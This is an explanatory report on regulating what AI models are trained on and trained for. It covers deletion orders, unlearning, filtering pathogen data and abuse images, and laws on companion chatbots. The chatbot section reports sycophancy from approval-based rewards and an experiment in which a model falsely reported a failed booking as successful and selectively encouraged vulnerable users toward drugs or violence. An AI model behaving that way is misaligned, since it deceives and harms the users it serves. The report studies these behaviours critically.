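| Avast | 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to protect users' privacy | The data it had passed to a subsidiary, and products or algorithms derived from it |

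The first deletion order had little practical effect because Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt. The order against Everalbum mattered more. The company had combined millions of faces from customers' photos with public datasets to train face recognition software, which it then sold to other businesses. In earlier privacy cases, the FTC had let companies keep technology built on data they should not have had, as Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained at the time. Even so, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, lost little. It said it had already launched a newer model that used none of those customers' data.

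The Rite Aid case is unusual because the main complaint was about how the pharmacy chain's face recognition system behaved. The system made thousands of false matches, and staff followed or confronted innocent customers. The FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and required it to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them too.

Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint and the other companies settled, so none of these cases tested in court how far the FTC's power extends. The commission must also rely heavily on a company's word that it has complied. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

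In 2025, the FTC also tightened its rule on children's privacy. An online service now needs a parent's separate consent to pass a child's data to another company for AI training, in addition to consent for using the service. This could prevent some cases in which the FTC would otherwise have to order deletion.

### Why large models are harder to delete

The models in the FTC cases had narrow uses, and much of their value came from the disputed data. Kurbo's algorithms used records from a children's weight-loss app, so deleting the algorithms took away what the company had gained by breaking the law, though it could still run the app.

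A general-purpose language model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and any one person's data is a tiny part of the training data. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 45 million of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. All 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement would make up about 1 per cent of that mix if they averaged the same length. Destroying the model under a court order would also destroy whatever it had learned from the other 99 per cent.

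A deletion order would also force a hospital or small software company that had built a product on the model to find a replacement, even though it had done nothing wrong. The order would not affect copies of the weights that the developer had already published.

The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order would create another problem, because it covered anything that came "in whole or in part" from the data. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, as the Olmo team did, so a similar order, read literally, could cover every later model from the same company that had learned from the one to be deleted. A regulator would have to decide which later models to include, and there is no obvious technical point at which the influence ends.

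### Removing the influence of data without retraining

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. One formal definition compares the result with a model trained from scratch without that data:

$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, x) \in S\,] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\,A(D \setminus x) \in S\,] + \delta$$

Here A is the training procedure, D is the full dataset, x is the data to remove, U is the unlearning procedure, and S is any set of models that could result. The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other, so a test could hardly tell the two apart. Researchers have proved such guarantees mainly for simple models. No one knows a practical way to prove one for a large language model.

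A developer can prepare for deletion before training. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into separate parts, or shards, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record's shard. With 20 equal shards, one deletion would cost about a twentieth of the original training, or about $137,500 for a run that cost $2.75 million, as Olmo's did.

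The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If 20 people ask for deletion and their records are spread at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

$$20\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 12.8$$

With 100 requests, almost every shard would need retraining. The separate models also tend to perform worse than one model trained on all the data, which is a serious drawback for a company whose product depends on scale.

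Most work on language models therefore focuses on adjusting the finished weights. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the text the model should forget. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried a more elaborate version on the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 model to give generic continuations in place of details from the stories. This took about one hour on a single chip, compared with 184,000 chip-hours for the original training. The model did nearly as well as before on standard tests, but when Adam Shostack questioned it in 2024, it mentioned Harry Potter repeatedly within a dozen attempts.

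Later experiments suggest that such methods often hide information rather than remove it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after quantisation, which is routinely used to save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge that was meant to be removed before quantisation, and 83 per cent after quantisation to four bits. A regulator that tested only the unquantised version could have approved a model from which users could recover most of the material by quantising it.

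Unlearning can still be useful when the problem is a particular output. If a chatbot gives out somebody's home address or reproduces nine songs, a developer can make this less likely with little effort and check the result with test questions. The EDPB's list of possible safeguards includes a procedure of this kind, in which people report memorised personal data and the developer tries to remove it. Unlearning is a much weaker remedy for unlawful training in general, because nobody can list every effect the data had.

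### Proportionality

Supporters of deletion argue that if the only penalty is a fine, a company can pay it and keep the benefit of breaking the law. A company that trained on stolen data while a competitor spent a year negotiating licences may keep its lead even after paying. The threat of losing a model is also more alarming than most fines, and it may persuade a developer to check its data before training, when problematic data is easy to leave out.

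The main objection is that deleting a model could cause a loss far out of proportion to the wrong, especially if the model was built mostly on lawful data and the people affected would gain little from its deletion. Compensation might better serve a person whose old forum post was among billions of documents. Deletion can also hurt victims if it destroys evidence they need for a lawsuit, which is why the *Bartz* settlement makes an exception for files that must be preserved by law.

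The EDPB's factors point towards leniency for large models, since they include both technical and financial feasibility. The danger is that the more a company spends on a model before anyone notices the breach, the less likely it is to lose the model, while a small firm with a cheap model may have to delete everything. A regulator could limit that advantage by giving financial cost little weight when the company knew it was breaking the law.

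Regulators also have options between fining a company and ordering it to delete a model. They could order the company to delete the dataset, suppress specific outputs in the current model, and leave the data out of the next one. Leading developers replace their models often, so the unlawful one might remain in use for only a year or so. The order would also have to cover synthetic data written by the old model, or the company could use it to pass on much of what that model had learned. An inspector could at least search the new dataset for the disputed documents, which is far easier than proving that no trace of them remains in a model's weights.

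## Keeping dangerous material out of training data

Because unlearning is unreliable, some developers and researchers try to leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Researchers and lawmakers have mostly discussed this for biological data that could help someone make a weapon, and for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, whoever holds them, but most biological data is public and lawful to use. The same study of a virus can help either a vaccine designer or an attacker.

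### Graded access to pathogen data

On 5 February 2026, the journal *Science* published a proposal to control access to the riskiest biological data. A University of Virginia academic summarised it in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), and some of the researchers behind the proposal give the details in a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). They are mainly concerned with biological AI models, which learn from genetic sequences and protein structures much as language models learn from text.

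There is some evidence that leaving data out weakens biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (letters) of DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 made poor predictions about human viruses. The protein model ESM3 also did worse on virus tasks when its developers left out viral proteins.

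Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General data on the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
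| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, with a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance, with a secure environment |

At the top two levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and get back only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY. Existing systems do not handle large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund one that can. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the system, because releasing their weights could also release what they had learned.

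Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write objective rules for each level, such as which virus families and how much data it covers. Before collecting any data, the scientist in charge would classify it. A local or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

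Much of this design is meant to address complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the research it oversees. Its committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists can rarely appeal. Several American biosafety policies also apply only to institutions that take government money, while the new rules would cover private companies too.

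The scheme would cover only newly produced data and leave existing data open. Nobody can recall risky data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Policymakers would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a serious outbreak.

The proposal therefore depends on future data adding something important to what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data, which comes from experiments that link a virus's genes to its effects, to do this. They acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If models can also predict its other effects from public sequences, the levels will need revision.

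### Filtering the text that language models read

A chatbot learns most of its biology from web pages and scientific papers that anyone can read. Its developer cannot restrict access to them but can leave them out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training some language models from scratch on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The models had 6.9 billion weights, about a fifth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model, and learned from 550 billion tokens.

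The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words from a list of specialist terms. More than 90 per cent contained too few of these terms to cause concern and passed immediately. A small classifier then checked the rest, to separate documents on worrying topics from those that merely shared some of their vocabulary. Because the word search needed little computation and the classifier processed few documents, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. For a training run like Olmo 3's, filtering would cost under $27,500.

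The team erred on the side of removing too much. In the main stage of training, it skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught, 8.4 per cent of the total. It used the classifier only in the final stage, as part of a milder filter that kept some harmless scientific text the word search had caught.

The team measured dangerous knowledge safely by using public multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could score 46 per cent on these just by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed.

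But the team left virology and medical genomics out of its test of ordinary biology because these fields overlap too much with the filtered topics. So the results do not show that a virologist would find a filtered model as useful as an unfiltered one.

Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on text about the filtered topics, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated text did not affect them, which matters because businesses routinely adapt published models to their own work.

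Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. The team argues that a person could run the same search, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can explain and combine many papers. A second safeguard, applied after training, made the models worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried.

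A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this limit. It could train a model without the sensitive material and let only vetted scientists connect the model to a database containing that material.

### What developers have reported

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

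Anthropic did publish a separate experiment that August. Its researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the models and tests differed.

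In 2026, however, Bloomfield and colleagues reported that further training had partly reversed Evo 2's weakness with human viruses, a finding made by some of the group. A published model of this kind is therefore safer if the excluded data is hard to get, which is one of their arguments for controlling the data itself. Such controls might also let developers publish more models openly, because attackers would lack the data to retrain them.

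### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, included child sexual abuse images. Gizmodo explained that the dataset was a list of links to images and their descriptions, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download the images. The researchers checked images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises known abuse images, and worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

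LAION-5B listed more than five billion images, so fewer than one in a million was suspect. The dataset would easily have passed a random-sample test like China's, but criminal law prohibits even a tiny share of illegal images. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* quotes the Stanford report's warning that having a downloaded copy "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images".

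LAION, the non-profit that maintained the list, took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024 with thousands of links removed. The new version did not affect copies that developers had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

Removing every illegal image from a dataset may not prevent a model from producing abuse images. Before the Stanford study, Fortune (2023) reported, researchers had thought that some image generators produced them essentially by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Both kinds of material are lawful, so they would remain in the dataset. A developer who relied on data alone would have to exclude at least one of them, so controls on the finished system are also necessary.

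### When checking is itself an offence

A developer who downloads a dataset to look for abuse images may end up possessing them. The developer can reduce this risk by comparing links or digital fingerprints with lists from child protection organisations, but this finds only images that someone has already identified. The UK accepts the same limitation when border officers scan phones for files in its national database of abuse images, since these scans miss newly made images.

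Testing a finished model creates a similar problem, because a tester who got it to produce an abuse image would have made an illegal image. According to Digit, the risk of prosecution kept developers from running such tests. The UK government argued that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

In late 2025, the UK government proposed a system of authorised testers. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could qualify. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets a minister make regulations that give these testers a defence to specified offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and can make it a crime to break the conditions. Testers have no defence under the section until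 the minister has made the regulations and then authorised them individually.

The exemption covers testing technology to find out whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or could use it to do so. It does not mention searching training data, but it does cover activities "in connection with" a test, so a company that searched a dataset while investigating a suspect model might qualify. A company that searched its data before training any model probably would not, although that is the best time to remove illegal images.

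The section also does not require anyone to test a model. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners said the government needed to do more.

### The rules in force

The strictest data rule for abuse images is ordinary criminal law. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that it is an offence in the UK to create, possess or distribute these images, including those made with AI. The law makes no general exception for companies that want to use them as training data.

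The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for the purpose of creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government says it targets people who optimise models for abuse, for example by training them on large collections of abuse images, and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. The offence depends on the model's purpose rather than its training data, so it is closer to a design rule than a data rule.

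No law in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to prohibit developers from training AI models on dangerous biological data, such as data on pathogens. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk that a model helps people make biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can comply.

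According to the law firm BCLP, the code gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure that may be appropriate. Other examples are changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages. Before placing a model on the market, providers that sign the code must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A provider can therefore train on every virology paper it can find and still comply, if its other safeguards reduce the risk enough. If it says it filtered its data, the AI Office can ask how, but proving that a dataset excludes something is much harder than proving it contains something.

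### The EU ban on systems that generate abuse images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned certain AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council added this behaviour rule to the AI Act in the July amendments.

Jarovsky (2026) quotes the conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. It also breaks the rule if the system's design, training or features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to generate such material.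 Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies.

Suppose a company trains an image generator on a dataset that contains a few hundred abuse images, but its safeguards reliably block such output. The company may have committed a possession offence, but its system would probably satisfy the ban. If a second company removes every illegal image from its data but its system still produces abuse images on request, the system is unlawful even though the data is lawful. An inspector could discover the second violation by testing the product, if national law allowed the test, but would need the dataset to discover the first.

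The ban lists training among the factors but does not require any particular dataset. A provider could filter its data, block certain requests, check images before showing them, or do all three. Training may matter more for published weights, because a user can switch off separate filters. A regulator would have to decide whether switching them off counts as a "significant technical modification".

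### The cost to science

No legitimate developer needs abuse images to train an image generator, so a developer loses little by excluding them. Dangerous biology documents, however, are rare and resemble useful ones. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains dangerous details, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly removing 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Applied to Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, the filter would remove about 92,000 dangerous documents and miss about 4,850. It would also remove 97 million harmless ones, or roughly 1,050 for every dangerous one it caught. Many of the harmless documents removed would probably be ordinary papers on infectious disease.

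Outbreaks are the hardest case for graded access, even with an exception for them. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines this problem. Scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. If the exception had depended on that declaration, the restrictions would have applied during the 19 days when open data was especially valuable. A safer rule would lift the restrictions at the first credible report of an outbreak and let the board restore them later.

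Researchers would also have less reason to share their work. The same academic, writing about a related plan to restrict access to biological AI tools, noted that university promotion committees reward open code and models, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. Small laboratories would have to pay to use a secure system, even if Congress paid to build it.

### Developers who do not comply

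A filter affects only the models of developers who use it. If nine companies remove dangerous biology from their training data and a tenth publishes a capable model trained on everything, an attacker will use the tenth company's model. The nine would have made their models less useful to virologists for little gain in safety. This is the main weakness of a voluntary filtering code, and a compulsory rule in one country would have the same problem if comparable models were available from another.

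Controls on the data itself have an advantage here, because developers cannot train on data they cannot get, even if they are based abroad or disagree with the rules. Producing functional data on viruses takes a laboratory and specialist skill, while the code and computing power to train a model are increasingly easy to obtain. But Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one of them published the data openly, developers everywhere could download it.

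Some developers will also have data that never passes through a public archive. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model could learn from proprietary or state-controlled datasets. Graded access would do little to stop a government from producing its own virus data and secretly training a model on it.

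## Companion chatbots and rules on what they are trained to do

A chatbot could harm people even if its developer removed every dangerous document from the training data, because training also rewards some replies over others. If the reward depends on users' approval or on how long they keep chatting, the model may learn to flatter them or to make them feel they need it. China and several US states have responded with rules or bills on companion chatbots, partly because American families had sued AI companies over suicides. Some of these rules and bills come close to banning a training objective.

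### Training on approval and engagement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum:

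$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here r is the answer's score on each signal and w is the weight of that signal. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest answer scores higher overall as long as the ratings have a weight below 0.5. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal is unchanged.

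In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

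Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used ratings from simulated users to further train a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

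In simulated therapy sessions, some users gave the model high ratings when it encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their personality, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Adding safety examples to the training did little to prevent the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers built the harmful preferences into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does.

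Some companies train for engagement on purpose. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned from their choices by lowering this loss:

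$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the rejected reply, and r is the reward model's score. σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if both replies get the same score and 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher. The same formula could be used to reward honesty, and the difference would appear only in the annotators' instructions.

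Meta also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether someone would write again within ten minutes, and used this prediction to choose replies for fine-tuning. A ban on engagement rewards might not cover this use.

In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. This does not show that users became dependent, because the models also became much better at following instructions and people may have enjoyed talking to better characters.

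*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to measuring dependence. In randomised trials with 3,534 people, researchers varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking models became less appealing, but people showed more signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship in future. Use over that period brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

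The researchers produced this behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activity, not by training it on engagement. The trials therefore show that a company could make a chatbot seek relationships without any training that a law could forbid, but not that engagement training causes attachment.

### China's rules on human-like services

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the State Administration for Market Regulation and three other agencies issued Interim Measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Customer service, study tools and work assistants are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

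Under Article 10, a provider must not make it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) paraphrases this as a rule that providers must not "design" services for these purposes. That is closer to the draft of December 2025, which the agencies changed in several ways:

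| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden aims | "Design goals" | "Service goals" |
| Stages with safety requirements | Design, operation, upgrade, termination | Deployment, operation, upgrade, termination |
| Chat data that needs separate consent for training | All interaction data and sensitive personal information | Only interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
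| Contents of the safety assessment | Included compliance with the ban on forbidden aims | Lists training data and hours of use, but not aims |
| Fines set by the Measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Whether the ban covers the reward depends on what counts as a goal. A companion chatbot company might advertise entertainment while training its model with a reward for replies that make users write back. A regulator that looked only at the company's plans and product features might find no violation, but it could use the reward code against the company if it also treated what the training rewards as evidence of the company's goal.

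Chen Zihan gave some support for the broader approach in the newspaper Legal Daily in November 2026. Chen argues that when individual messages are acceptable but together amount to emotional manipulation, regulators have to trace the problem back to the interaction mechanisms, product design and service goals.

Changing "design" to "service" ties the rule less closely to the development stage, but it may also close a gap. A ban on training objectives might have missed Chai Research's engagement scorer, which was clearly part of the service.

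Even on the broad reading, a regulator would have to show that the company aimed to make users addicted or dependent, not just to prolong conversations. Article 8 may be easier to apply because it forbids conduct regardless of the company's goal. It bars providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It seems to require all of these together, so it might not cover a user who grew dependent but kept seeing friends.

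Like the rules behind China's numerical data tests, Article 11 requires training data to come from lawful sources and conform to "socialist core values". Providers must clean and label the data, guard against poisoning and tampering, and assess the safety of any synthetic data. They must also make the model's output safer through methods such as negative sampling, which uses examples of what the model should avoid, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad answers. These methods affect what training rewards or penalises, as well as which text it uses.

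The draft's consent rule for chat data worried companies most. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, noted that almost all companies used conversations for training by default and let users opt out. They expected the agencies to soften or drop the rule, and Article 16 now requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, still expect that companies will have to revise their opt-outs.

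A message about depression would count as sensitive because Chinese law includes health data in that category, but a record that the user wrote back within ten minutes probably would not. Without consent, a provider could therefore still collect engagement signals but would have to leave out many of the conversations that show how to hold a vulnerable person's attention.

A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches the service, adds human-like features or makes major technical changes. It must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The office reviews the reports each year and can inspect a company that has not assessed its service properly. App stores must check the assessment before listing an app.

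If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a service with 100,000 monthly users, the maximum is 2 yuan per user. Authorities can also order the company to stop the service, which would cost it far more. Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the rules to turn companies away from maximising engagement.

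### Tennessee's felony bill and the version in Kansas

In December 2025, a Tennessee senator introduced Senate Bill 1493, which addressed training directly. Under the original text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493*, it would have been a crime to "knowingly train" AI to do any of the following:

- encourage or support suicide
- encourage or support criminal homicide
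- provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation
- develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion
- act as a licensed health professional or give information as if it were one
- behave so much like a person that a user would feel able to befriend it
- encourage people to isolate themselves from family, friends or carers, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
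- simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

Each offence would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison. Anyone harmed could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages. A court could have shut the system down until the developer corrected it, and could have ordered new training.

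The bill defined training as using data "and other information" to teach a system to learn from data, so that it could later make decisions. This definition would cover pre-training and fine-tuning, and a reward probably counts as "other information". It would also cover building a language model that the developer knew would be used to teach the AI, such as a model that writes practice conversations for a companion app. But it arguably would not cover a company that only instructed a finished model to play a devoted girlfriend.

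Another drafting flaw was that the bill's exceptions, read literally, would have protected nobody. The definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot" left out customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. But the offence was to train "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined to include almost any machine-based system that makes predictions or decisions.

China's Measures require a provider to comfort users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. Under the ban on emotional support, a developer that trained a chatbot to do this could have committed a felony in Tennessee.

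None of this became law, although several websites wrongly report that a felony law passed. The legislature replaced the text with an order for a study and enacted it as Public Chapter 1066. TACIR, the state commission carrying out the study, will examine how large the risks are, how they arise and which remedies would work best. Its *Research Plan* (2026) schedules the final report for January 2027. Tennessee did pass a separate law that prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. That law covers part of one item on the original list, but it regulates what the chatbot does, so nobody has to prove how the developer trained it.

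The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 405* (2026), introduced in January, copied the list and the definition of training but created no crime. Instead, the attorney general or an injured person could sue, and a court could impose a fine of up to $50,000 per violation on top of damages. A civil case would be easier to prove than a criminal one because claimants generally have to show only that their account is more likely true than not, and they can demand internal documents before trial.

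### Rules on behaviour and effects in California and the EU

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, mostly regulates how companion chatbots behave. Operators must make clear that users are not talking to a person, and refer anyone at risk of self-harm to suicide prevention services. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue. An early version would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that clause.

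A tester can check the reminders with an ordinary account, which is an advantage over SB 1493. But a chatbot that gives every reminder on time could still have learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving. China's Measures go a little further. They require a reminder every two hours, and they also require the service to stop when a user asks to leave and forbid it from continuing the conversation to delay them.

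The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

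If a company released a model like the one that Williams and colleagues trained, and it persuaded a few users to take drugs, an authority could rely on the words "or the effect" even though the company had aimed only for good ratings. The company might reply that nobody had chosen the technique, so it was not "purposefully" manipulative. The Act's preamble weakens that defence by stating that the provider need not have intended the harm. A case based on emotional dependence alone would be harder to make, because the authority would have to show that growing attached to a chatbot was a significant harm and had changed a decision.

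### Proving what a developer trained for

A developer's purpose may appear in its reward code, its instructions to annotators, its rules for selecting data, and the measurements it uses to decide which version to release. Sometimes the purpose is public. For example, a prosecutor who wanted to show that Meta trained its characters for engagement could quote Nie and colleagues. But companies would probably stop publishing such statements if they could lead to prison.

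Engagement also differs from the harms in these laws. Under Tennessee's general criminal law, people knowingly cause a result if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had little more warning than its testers' unease, which would hardly meet that standard. A company that added a similar training signal today would find it harder to claim it did not know the risk, but a prosecutor would still need evidence about that company's own model.

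A rule that makes companies liable only if they know about users' dependence on their chatbots discourages them from testing for it. A company that tests and finds dependence becomes liable, while a careless competitor that never tests is safer. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring companies to test or by treating a failure to test as negligence.

Another approach is to measure what the training changed. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so a regulator could ask for the versions from before and after the reward stage and compare them. The choice of test users would matter a great deal. If a model manipulates only the most vulnerable 2 per cent, the chance that 50 randomly chosen user profiles include none of them is:

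$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The regulator would need to include lonely, suggestible and distressed users deliberately.

A rule could limit how much training increases a behavior such as flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training method that keeps a model from becoming more likely to agree with users' views, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary training would have produced. Enforcing such a legal limit would not require proof of anyone's purpose. The limit would work better for flattery than for dependence, because a tester can measure agreement in a single conversation but may have to follow people for weeks to see attachment.

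### Models that nobody trained for companionship

GPT-4o was a general assistant, but OpenAI acknowledged after the update that many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". Zhang Ying, in an article for Internet Law Review, asks whether China can set the scope of its rules by type of service when general chatbots can also cause dependence.

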